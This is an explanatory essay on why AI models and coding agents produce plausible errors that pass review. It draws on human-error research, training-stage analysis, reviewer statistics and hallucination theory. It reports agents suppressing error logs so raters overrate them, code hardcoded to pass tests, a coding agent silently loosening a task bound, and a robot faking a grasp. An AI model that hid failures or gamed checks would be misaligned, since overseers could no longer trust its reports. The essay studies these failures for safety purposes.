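# Why AI models trained to produce plausible output make mistakes that look like correct work

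## What it means for a mistake to look like correct work

A language model is a program that writes by predicting which text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to give answers that people like and that pass automatic checks. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a job over many steps, such as opening files and running software, and report back at the end. Much of this work is good, but some of it is wrong in a way that is hard to notice, like a summary that reads well but gets the dates wrong. A plausible error is a wrong output that a reviewer of ordinary care would take for correct work. A visible error is one that people notice without any special check, for instance because the program crashes or the result is empty. Researchers disagree about where plausible errors come from and how typical they are of AI.

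In an invented example, the marketing manager of an online shop asks an agent for a mailing list "without inactive customers". She means customers who have closed their accounts. The shop's database lists 12,000 customers, 900 of them with closed accounts, and has a column that marks each account as open or closed.

Suppose the agent tries to remove records with the status "inactive", but no record has that value. It returns all 12,000 names with a note that it removed 0 customers. This is a literal failure, meaning that the output follows the words of the request but defeats its purpose.

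Now suppose the agent takes "inactive" to mean that someone has bought nothing for a year, as many marketing people do. It removes 4,300 customers, writes and runs a test to check that everyone left has a recent purchase, and returns 7,700 names with a clear paragraph on what it did. This mistake is a misreading, in which the agent does competent work on a different task from the one the requester meant. The new list leaves out 3,650 people whose accounts are open and keeps 250 who bought something during the year and then closed their accounts.

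Both lists are wrong. The tidy one is wrong about 3,900 people and the other about 900. Yet the literal failure comes with a zero that should make almost anyone stop, while the misreading comes with a passing test. An output can be wrong without the error showing, even when the error is serious.

Whether an error shows also depends on where someone looks. A person who opens only the first agent's file, and skips the note about the zero, sees 12,000 ordinary names. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a real case. One of the firm's programs crashed, and a developer asked the model Claude for a fix. Claude's explanation seemed plausible even to the person who had written the code, and the fix stopped the crash, but the program's output was now empty. Someone could easily have approved the fix after only reading it, though running the program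 and checking its output would have revealed the problem.

### The right task done badly and the wrong task done well

Misreadings are hard to catch because of where the evidence of the error lies. An error of execution, where the agent takes on the right task but does it badly, is easier to catch. For example, an agent might correctly set out to remove closed accounts but miss 200 old records that spell "Closed" with a capital letter. It then reports in its summary that the list contains no closed accounts. Anyone who searches the file can find the contradiction, because they have both the claim and the counterexamples in front of them.

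The misread mailing list has no such contradiction. The summary describes a filter on purchases, the filter works as described, and the test passes because the agent based it on the same reading of the request. The list conflicts with what the manager meant, but that isn't in the file, so a colleague who checks the list against the summary will find it correct. Someone would mostly need outside knowledge to notice the error. For example, a person who knows that about 900 customers have closed their accounts would find 4,300 removals strange.

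Psychologists made a similar distinction for human error decades ago. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, contrasts slips with mistakes, where the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake.

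Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, reviewed research on how people notice slips and mistakes. People often catch a slip from the action itself, because it clashes with what they were trying to do. A mistake follows the plan, so they notice it from its outcome or because another person steps in.

The analogy with AI is useful but loose, because Reason's physician has both the goal and the plan, whereas a manager has the goal and leaves the plan to the agent. Blavier and colleagues also cite evidence that outsiders detect mistakes more easily than slips. This should help anyone who relies on review, though the benefit presumably depends on the outsider bringing a fresh view.

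Real misreadings by agents look much like the invented one. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compares two coding agents (language models that read, edit and run software over many steps) on the same search for signals in simulated data. The instructions set a lower bound on signal strength. Codex followed them literally, which was the better reading here. Claude Code moved the bound to the level at which the search counts a signal as detected, and didn't say so. The paper describes the result as cleaner but the test as less challenging, and a clean result gives nobody a reason to check for a changed bound.

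*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16,118 episodes, across 20,574 real coding sessions, in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes, more often than it had written faulty code for the right task (18%). In one misreading, a developer asked for pagination, got a page that scrolled forever, and had to ask how to reach the next page. Malformed commands and similar slips made up only 3%, and these often produced an immediate error message. The figures cover only errors that developers noticed and complained about, so they leave out any misreading that went undetected.

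Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different method and got a different ranking. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, they studied 400 attempts by four models at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. They split each model's written reasoning into single checkable claims, about 191 per attempt, and used another model to check the claims against the evidence. The share of faulty claims was 5.5% for claims about what the task required, 13.5% for claims about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7% for claims about how a fix would work.

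Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. A benchmark has to state its requirements well enough to grade against them, but in 44% of the misreadings that Tang and colleagues found, the developer's request left out something important.

The results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that execution errors are not always visible. They traced two thirds of the 188 incorrect patches (proposed changes to a program's code) to faulty claims, and some faulty claims left defects that the tests missed. In one case, the agent understood the task and followed a sensible procedure, but its patch relied on the false claim that the code already handled every e-mail field in a numbered series, when it handled only the first two.

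### What each stage of training rewards

The Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls AI systems "plausibility engines" rather than "truth engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. How well "plausibility engine" describes a model depends on the stage of training.

The phrase "trained to produce plausible output" best fits pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, piece by piece. Each adjustment raises the probability the model gives to whatever the writer put next, so training favors true statements only to the extent that people tend to write them at that point. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" It may well continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions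 tend to come in lists.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on worked examples so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. These examples teach form more reliably than judgment. Verma trained a model on thousands of records of experts who searched, found the results thin and searched again. On a real question, the model wrote a tidy query, got mediocre results and answered without searching again.

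Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers often use their choices to train a reward model, which predicts human judgments and can score far more outputs than people could read. They then adjust the language model towards high scores. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this stage as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Verma says more bluntly that flattery and padding can get undeservedly high scores from the reward model. A rater who saw the request and the misread mailing list, but couldn't ask the manager what she meant, would have little reason to mark the list down.

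Training on checkable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this kind of training the major new stage of 2025. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple version. The model writes five answers to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer scores 0 however fluent it is, so Klein's phrase fits this stage much less well.

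The check still has to measure the right thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. For coding tasks, the check is usually a set of tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) points out that an incorrect solution that passes the tests earns the full reward, so training reinforces it. The team argues more broadly that every check is a stand-in for what somebody wants, and that people often can't say fully what they want until they see a counterexample. The manager in the example might well have said "closed accounts" only after she noticed that thousands of her customers were missing.

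### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects. Either rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer tells wrong work from correct work, because a reviewer can avoid all false alarms by approving everything, or all false acceptances by rejecting everything.

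Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, provide real counts. They had three Claude models, each at three levels of effort, review the same 90 agent-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. That makes nine reviews per patch. Added together, the verdicts were:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 290 | 205 | 495 |
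| Correct patches | 288 | 27 | 315 |

The false acceptance rate is 290 out of 495, or 59%. The false alarm rate is 27 out of 315, or 9%.

Every patch in the study had already passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so the sample contained plausible errors and left out code that fails at once. The 59% is therefore not the share of all bad code that gets past an AI reviewer. The label "wrong" is also open to question for 32 of the 55 patches that received it because, as Shen and colleagues note, the original request may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks.

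The false acceptance rate also differs from what users usually care about, which is the share of accepted work that is wrong. In the table, about half of the accepted patches are wrong, but only because Shen and colleagues deliberately picked so many wrong ones. They found that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. If the same reviewers checked correct and wrong patches in that proportion and made errors at the same rates, about 11% of the patches they accepted would be wrong, compared with 17% without review.

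### Four views and three questions of fact

There are four main views on why plausible errors happen and how much they matter. The first is that training causes them, because if it removes the mistakes its judges can spot, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that pass inspection. The second is that they come from missing information. The manager never said what "inactive" meant, and a model rewarded more for guessing than for asking will fill the gap with something sensible. The third is that the problem lies with the reviewer, who may find the purchase filter as natural as the agent did, lean towards a first answer, or trust a machine too readily. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that AI mistakes are often odd rather than convincing, and that better checks can catch many of the convincing ones.

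These views can all be partly true, but they differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to spot or only changes how many there are. If errors are just as hard to spot without that training, it is less likely to be the cause, and the other explanations become more plausible. The second is how often reviewers accept wrong work, and how far that rate falls when they get better tools. A large fall would favor the sceptics. The third is whether literal failures are easier to catch than misreadings. The literal failure in the mailing list example was easy to catch mainly because the agent's note contained a zero, and many literal failures won't come with such a clue.

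## The view that training selects mistakes that pass inspection

During training, a judge scores the model's outputs, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that score well. The judge can be a person, a reward model or an automatic check such as a set of tests. Errors that the judge detects lower the score and become less common, but an output with an error that the judge misses scores as well as correct work would, so training doesn't discourage it. After enough training, most of the remaining errors should be ones that the judge can't detect. Users who check the model's work in much the same way will tend to miss them too.

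The argument applies whenever the judge misses some errors, even if the judge is careful and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. It can support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that training makes plausible errors a larger share of the model's errors. A stronger claim is that polish stops being a sign of correctness. The strongest is that training creates misleading errors that the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

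### Filtering changes the mix of errors

An invented example shows how much follows from filtering alone. A model makes 1,000 attempts at a range of tasks. Of these, 700 are correct, 200 contain visible errors and 100 contain plausible errors. A judge passes 95% of the correct outputs, 5% of the visible errors and 80% of the plausible ones. If training simply left the model with the mix of outputs that the judge passes, the change would look like this:

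| | All attempts | Attempts the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 665 |
| Visible errors | 200 | 10 |
| Plausible errors | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 755 |
| Errors as a share of outputs | 30% | 12% |
| Plausible errors as a share of errors | 33% | 89% |
| Plausible errors as a share of outputs | 10% | 10.6% |

The model is now far more reliable, but its typical error is much harder to spot. Suppose a reviewer has the same strengths and weaknesses as the judge. She would accept 30% of the original errors but 72% of the ones that remain. She would catch an error in about one output in 30, although about one in eight is wrong. If she estimates the model's reliability from the errors she catches, she will think the model is much more reliable than it is.

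Yet plausible errors are hardly more common after filtering. Their share of all outputs rises from 10% to 10.6%, and only because the judge has removed so many other outputs. Even if the judge rejected every visible error and passed plausible errors as readily as correct work, the share of plausible errors would rise only to 12.5%.

In this example, filtering more than doubles the false acceptance rate without adding any plausible errors, so a higher rate after training does not prove that a model has become more misleading. Supporting the strongest claim would require evidence that plausible errors became more common as a share of all the tasks the model was given.

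### Polish stops being a sign of correctness

Readers often judge work by how it looks before they check whether it is correct, and in mathematics this used to work reasonably well. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe it as a sense of smell. Experienced mathematicians get an impression of how convincing a proof is well before they have checked the steps. This impression is useful because mathematicians with good intuition tend to write convincing proofs that are largely correct, while those without it tend to leave enough superficial problems to make a reader suspicious. Referees rely on it more as proofs get longer, since papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages and few people check every line.

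Terence Tao, the second author and a Fields Medalist, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

In a 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Terence Tao*), Tao said that AI-generated proofs can look "superficially flawless", partly because reinforcement learning has trained models to produce text that looks correct. He added that the errors look stupid once someone finds them. Tao and Klowden give a more general reason, that developers design these models to produce outputs that look as much like correct human proofs as possible.

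If polish comes from rewards, it supports the view that judges select for plausible errors. But a model could also learn polish in pretraining, by imitating people who write well, and polish would then stop being a sign of correctness even if no judge ever rewarded it. Rewards and pretraining probably both contribute, so the loss of that sign is, on its own, fairly weak evidence that selection by a judge is the cause.

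Polished writing can also hide where an error is likely to be. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) points out that human authors leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. Readers can use these traces to decide where to slow down. An AI-written proof may present hard steps as if they were as easy as routine ones. Tao's main concern is that people will learn less from such proofs, but a referee with limited time also loses a guide to which steps need the most careful checking.

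All of this is the testimony of one very good mathematician. The closest measurements come from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They took papers posted to three large online archives before peer review and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which ones had been written with help from a language model. They then measured how complex the writing was, based on sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which papers from 2023 onwards had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among papers that had them. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

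The result fits Tao's claim, with some caveats. Complex writing isn't necessarily polished, and an unpublished paper may still be correct. The study can't establish cause, since researchers with weaker results may have relied more on AI for elaborate prose. It also covers only models from early 2024 or before. Peer reviewers gave the scores, and they marked the elaborate AI-assisted papers down. In those cases elaborate prose was no longer a sign of good work, but it didn't get weak work past the reviewers.

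As models have become more capable, polished AI proofs have become much more likely to be correct, but readers still can't use polish to tell right proofs from wrong ones if the wrong ones are equally polished. Tao's essay reports on the second round of First Proof, an independent test in which AI systems tried ten research-level problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. Expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one system's solution on seven of the ten.

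### Training creates new misleading errors

The strongest claim is easier to assess if we separate three quantities. True correctness is how well an output does what the requester wanted. The human rating is how good a person thinks the output is, given what they see and know. The training reward is the number that training uses to adjust the model, and in preference training it usually comes from a reward model. The misread mailing list has low correctness but could get a high rating and a high reward.

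Sometimes a quirk in the reward model makes the reward higher than any person's rating would be. Training can then push the AI model towards outputs that people find strange or bad, and these errors tend to be visible. People can also rate an output more highly than it deserves, in which case training can push the model towards outputs that mislead them. Even a reward model that predicts human ratings perfectly doesn't prevent this, because the ratings themselves are wrong.

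OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example of misleading behavior in a simulated robot. In the training method, developed with DeepMind, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. About 900 of these choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to judge on video. Grasping an object is harder to judge because a flat image gives little sense of depth, and one robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge distances.

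Training reinforced the fake grasp as well as filtering out mistakes that evaluators could see. Robots trained with this method start by acting at random, so the fake grasp was presumably rare until human approval made it the robot's usual behavior. The fix changed only what the evaluators could see, which suggests that the mistake depended on their limited view.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned the idea into a theorem. It concerns a human rater who sees only part of what an agent did, for instance a log file instead of the whole computer. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

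- Every complete course of events has a true value, and the rater cares about that value.
- What happened fully determines what the rater sees, but different events can look the same to her.
- From what she sees, she forms a belief about what might have happened. The apparent value of the events is the average true value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.
- When she compares two attempts, she usually prefers the one with the higher apparent value, and the bigger the difference, the more reliably she does so.
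- The training process has unlimited comparisons to learn from and treats them as if she had seen everything.

Under these assumptions, the agent that training favors is the one with the highest average apparent value, which need not have the highest average true value. The rater can be wrong about an attempt in two directions. She overestimates it if its apparent value is above its true value, and underestimates it if the apparent value is below. Averaged over everything an agent does, this gives a simple identity:

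apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If one agent is best by true value only and another is best by apparent value only, the second has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the first. The left side of the identity is therefore larger for the second agent, so the right side must be too. This means the rater overestimates the second agent more, underestimates it less, or both.

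Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater, and the definition doesn't require the agent to intend it. They call the second result overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true value to make sure the rater notices its good work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

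In one example, an agent installs software, and the rater sees only the log. The agent first installs a graphics card driver, which always works. It can then stop, which is worth 1 point, or try to install a toolkit that needs the driver, which works half the time. Installing both is worth 11 points. If the toolkit fails, the outcome is worth −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the agent has suppressed the error message, because the rater dislikes hidden failures.

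An agent that logs everything gets 11 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of 3.5. The rater sees what happened, so the apparent value is also 3.5. An agent that suppresses error messages gets 11 half the time and −5 the other half, for an average of 3.0. But when the toolkit fails, the log shows only that the driver installed correctly, as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. If the rater considers the two explanations equally likely, she values that log at −2, halfway between −5 and 1. The apparent value of suppressing errors is the average of 11 and −2, or 4.5.

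So hiding errors is worse, at 3.0 against 3.5, but looks better, at 4.5 against 3.5. When Lang and colleagues ran this case with a simulated rater, the trained agent learned to hide errors. With these values, hiding errors looks better unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a log with no errors means a hidden failure, and few people are that suspicious.

The agent that hides errors fails just as often as the honest one, but its errors are plausible instead of visible. The same thing could happen in the filtering example. A filter can discard the 245 outputs that the judge rejects, but a trained model still has to answer those requests. If training teaches it to do the tasks properly, plausible errors barely increase. But if the 300 tasks it got wrong are beyond its ability, training might only change its errors to match the mix that the judge lets through, which is 80 plausible errors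 for every 10 visible ones. The model would then make plausible errors on about 267 of the 1,000 requests instead of 100, and would be no more accurate than before.

This is probably the best case for the strongest claim. It also suggests looking for the effect on tasks that are too hard for the model and where an honest failure scores worse than one that looks correct. As models improve, fewer routine requests should meet these conditions, although people also tend to give better models harder work.

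The theorem is more limited than its title suggests. It guarantees at least one of the two failures, and one of them, overjustification, wastes effort without necessarily making anything wrong. It doesn't apply if the agent that looks best is also the best, and it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in a model that has had a realistic amount of training. Lang and colleagues also show that if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. However, they describe their model of the rater as optimistic, since real people also get tired, misunderstand things and make inconsistent choices.

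The theorem also fits hidden failures better than misreadings. It assumes a rater who knows what she wants but not what happened. Someone who rates the misread mailing list can see what happened but doesn't know what the manager meant by "inactive". The theorem doesn't fit this case even if the manager's meaning counts as a hidden fact, because it assumes that the agent can see all such facts, and here the agent doesn't know the meaning either. At most, training could teach the agent to choose the reading that raters find most natural. If most raters would read "inactive" as the agent did, their approval would reinforce the mistake without the agent hiding anything.

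None of this shows that preference training has made real language models more misleading to real people. Wen and co-authors tested that directly, and their experiment has drawn criticism.

### When the judge is a set of tests

When tests replace human ratings, the argument leads to somewhat different predictions. Tests, like human raters, cover only part of what a program does, because they run it on particular inputs and check particular results. The errors that survive should therefore be in behavior that the tests don't cover. Shen and colleagues found errors of this kind in the Django patches that passed the ordinary tests but failed the stricter ones, though their study doesn't show whether training made such errors more common.

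The human rater in the installation example might learn that a silent log is a bad sign, but a test that checks only for the absence of error messages will pass the hidden failure every time until somebody rewrites the test.

Tests, however, don't reward code for looking correct. Suppose a program has to calculate shipping costs, and the tests check three sample orders. A model could pass by writing code that recognizes those three orders and returns the expected prices. Tao told Live Science that if people give AI systems a goal, "they will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. The shipping code would pass every test, but any programmer who read it would see the trick at once. So training on tests alone should produce errors that are plausible to someone who relies on the test results but often visible to someone who reads the code. For training on human ratings, the argument predicts that the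 surviving errors should be ones that readers miss.

Developers usually combine the two kinds of training. An error that survives both has to pass the tests and read well. There should be fewer such errors, because each check catches some that the other misses, but they should be harder to find by testing or by reading.

The predictions also depend on how much of the work the check covers. In the 2025 interview, Tao explained that problems with a numerical answer suit reinforcement learning because the answer is clearly right or wrong. A long proof in ordinary language needs a human grader, and nobody can hire enough of them for billions of training runs. If only the final number is checked, a model can earn full reward for a correct answer reached by a faulty argument. The surviving errors should then be in the argument, which matters a great deal if the user wanted the argument.

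The alternative is to have the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Tao told Live Science that this would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs. A proof with a faulty step can't earn any reward, however well it reads. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a model could prove a slightly different theorem from the one she asked for and still pass. As checks on how models carry out a task improve, misreadings of the task should therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors, even if they become no more common.

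## The view that convincing mistakes are guesses at missing information

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect convincing mistakes even when a judge catches every wrong answer, which selection by the judge could not explain. Its explanation doesn't require any pressure to fool anyone. A model learns what a birthday or a book title looks like, but it can't work out from patterns when a particular person was born. When it lacks the fact, it writes something of the right form, and most scoring systems give it no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

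Kalai and colleagues asked the AI model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to doubt it, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations.

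### Why misspellings disappear and wrong birthdays remain

Correct spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them. Other people's birthdays reveal nothing about Kalai's. To make this difference exact, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a text with an easier task, which is deciding whether a given text is valid. They call the easier task Is-It-Valid, and the comparison has four steps:

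1. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E. Assume that the training text contains no errors at all.
2. Build a test. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors drawn at random from E, each with the same chance.
3. Use the language model to take the test. The model gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count the model's answer as "valid", and otherwise as "error".
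4. Compare how often these answers are wrong with how often the model produces an error when it writes.

The result is a lower bound on the model's errors:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors.
- δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text. Take all the texts that the model puts above the threshold. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and the total probability that they have in the source of the training text.

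The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. First, the model may accept an error. It does this only if it would write that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. Second, the model may reject valid texts because it gives them too little probability. If δ is small, the model still gives about the right total probability to everything below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

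Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a question about a birthday has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that texts about some little-known people give the birthday 80% of the time and otherwise list it as unknown. A model that has learned this ratio but has never seen these people's birthdays writes "I don't know" 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of 365 dates at random.

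In the test, 40% of the items are right dates, 10% are "I don't know" and 50% are wrong dates. The model gives each date a probability of 0.8/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right ones. It therefore gets 40% of the items wrong. It says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does, so δ is 0, and the bound is:

err ≥ 2 × 0.40 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.795

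The model's real error rate is 0.8 × 364/365, or 79.8%, which is very close to the bound. Although the training text contained no mistakes and many examples of people admitting ignorance, the model makes up a date four times out of five.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. Its δ would be 0.8, because it would abstain far more often than the training text does, and the bound would guarantee nothing. But pretraining works against such a model because it optimizes the fit to the training text, and whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold up or down would improve that fit. The bound guarantees nothing for spelling either, because a well-trained model can tell correct spellings from misspellings, so err_iiv is close to zero.

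The theory covers only plausible texts, so it can't by itself explain why errors look plausible. But it does suggest that training removes errors of form first and leaves errors of content, because date formats, citation layouts and a confident tone all have patterns that a model can learn.

### What facts seen only once reveal

The bound doesn't show how many facts a model lacks, but two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had already found a way to estimate the number in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They used a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

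Facts behave in much the same way. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in similar text later will be ones the model has never seen. A model that fits the training text well will state dates for those people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The birthdays that appear once are only used to estimate how many are missing, and the model may remember the ones it saw once perfectly well.

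The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its theorem shows that a model with a δ of zero, trained on 100 million birthday statements of which 20% appear only once, will have an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learning method that would hold the rate to about 20%, so the 18% estimate can't be far too low.

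Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that choose each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how many facts appeared only once. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. (The theorem allows for a figure below 100%, because the models' fit to the data also got worse.)

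They then repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, to make models overconfident about those examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. In experiments with real language models, the drop was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The theory explains this result because it allows a model to make fewer errors when it fits the training text less well.

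### Why guessing survives later training

The bound on errors applies to pretrained models and may not hold after later training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. It is therefore unclear why models still guess after so much further training.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way people score answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never does worse. Even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Training on checkable rewards often scores answers the same way.

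In the selection argument, an error survives because the judge fails to notice it. Right-or-wrong scoring does not discourage guessing even if the judge catches every wrong birthday, because a wrong answer and an admission of not knowing both score zero. Better judges would not solve this problem unless they also scored answers differently.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument in *Nature*, show the effect on two OpenAI models. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column adds what each model would score if a wrong answer cost a point:

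| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

In the table, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But when the instructions stated that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy in the table was lower because it abstained more often, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

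The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is t/(1−t) points, the average score for answering is:

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering gains points on average. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, an error corrected in the *Nature* version.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it loses 0.2 points on average, so it should say "I don't know".

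Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain when the stakes are high. They tested this on four leading models with a simple precaution: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When only accuracy counted, the precaution looked harmful, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the precaution raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

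That supports the claim about incentives, but the models guessed too often even when told the penalties. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. Part of the problem must therefore be that models misjudge how likely their answers are to be right, or that earlier training left a tendency to guess that an instruction doesn't undo.

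Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage models to guess, but they don't measure how much of a model's guessing comes from this. Their argument is reasonable, since developers choose data, methods and models partly by their headline benchmark scores, and some tuned models do avoid fewer questions than earlier ones.

### From missing facts to missing instructions

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave a third answer. All three were wrong. A careful human assistant might have said "I don't know" or asked where the abbreviation came from.

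This suggests extending the account from facts about the world to facts about the requester, such as what the manager of the online shop meant by "inactive", which the model also can't determine from the text it is given. This extension is an inference from the theory, and the 2025 paper explicitly excludes such cases. In its example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cell phones. Nobody could detect that misunderstanding from the question and answer alone, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition of an error.

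Suppose 70% of the people who ask for a list "without inactive customers" mean customers who have stopped buying, and 30% mean closed accounts. A pretrained model that matched these proportions would choose the right reading 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training that rewards success would teach it to choose the more common reading every time, which is right for 70% of requests. The model would then make fewer mistakes overall, but everyone who meant closed accounts would get the wrong list.

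A guess at a meaning is far more likely to be right than a guess at a birthday, because there are only a few likely readings. That makes the habit harder to discourage. A model that is 70% confident should still hold back if the threshold is 75%, but right-or-wrong scoring sets the threshold at zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that such scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification. In a test where nobody can reply, a question to the user counts as a blank. In real work, a question takes the manager a few seconds to answer and could save her mailing list. This is one reason researchers have run experiments with agents that can ask.

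Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, described this pattern in January 2026, soon after he began letting agents do about 80% of his coding. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports his list of their weaknesses. The top one is that they make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking. He also complained that they don't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or push back when they should. In his view, they now make "subtle conceptual errors" instead of the simple syntax errors of earlier models.

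Karpathy's list is one expert's impression of models that are now about a year old. It also doesn't separate assumptions that only the user could have corrected from ones the agent could have checked itself. In the real coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, more than half of the misreadings followed requests that apparently left out nothing important.

### Plausible errors with nothing missing

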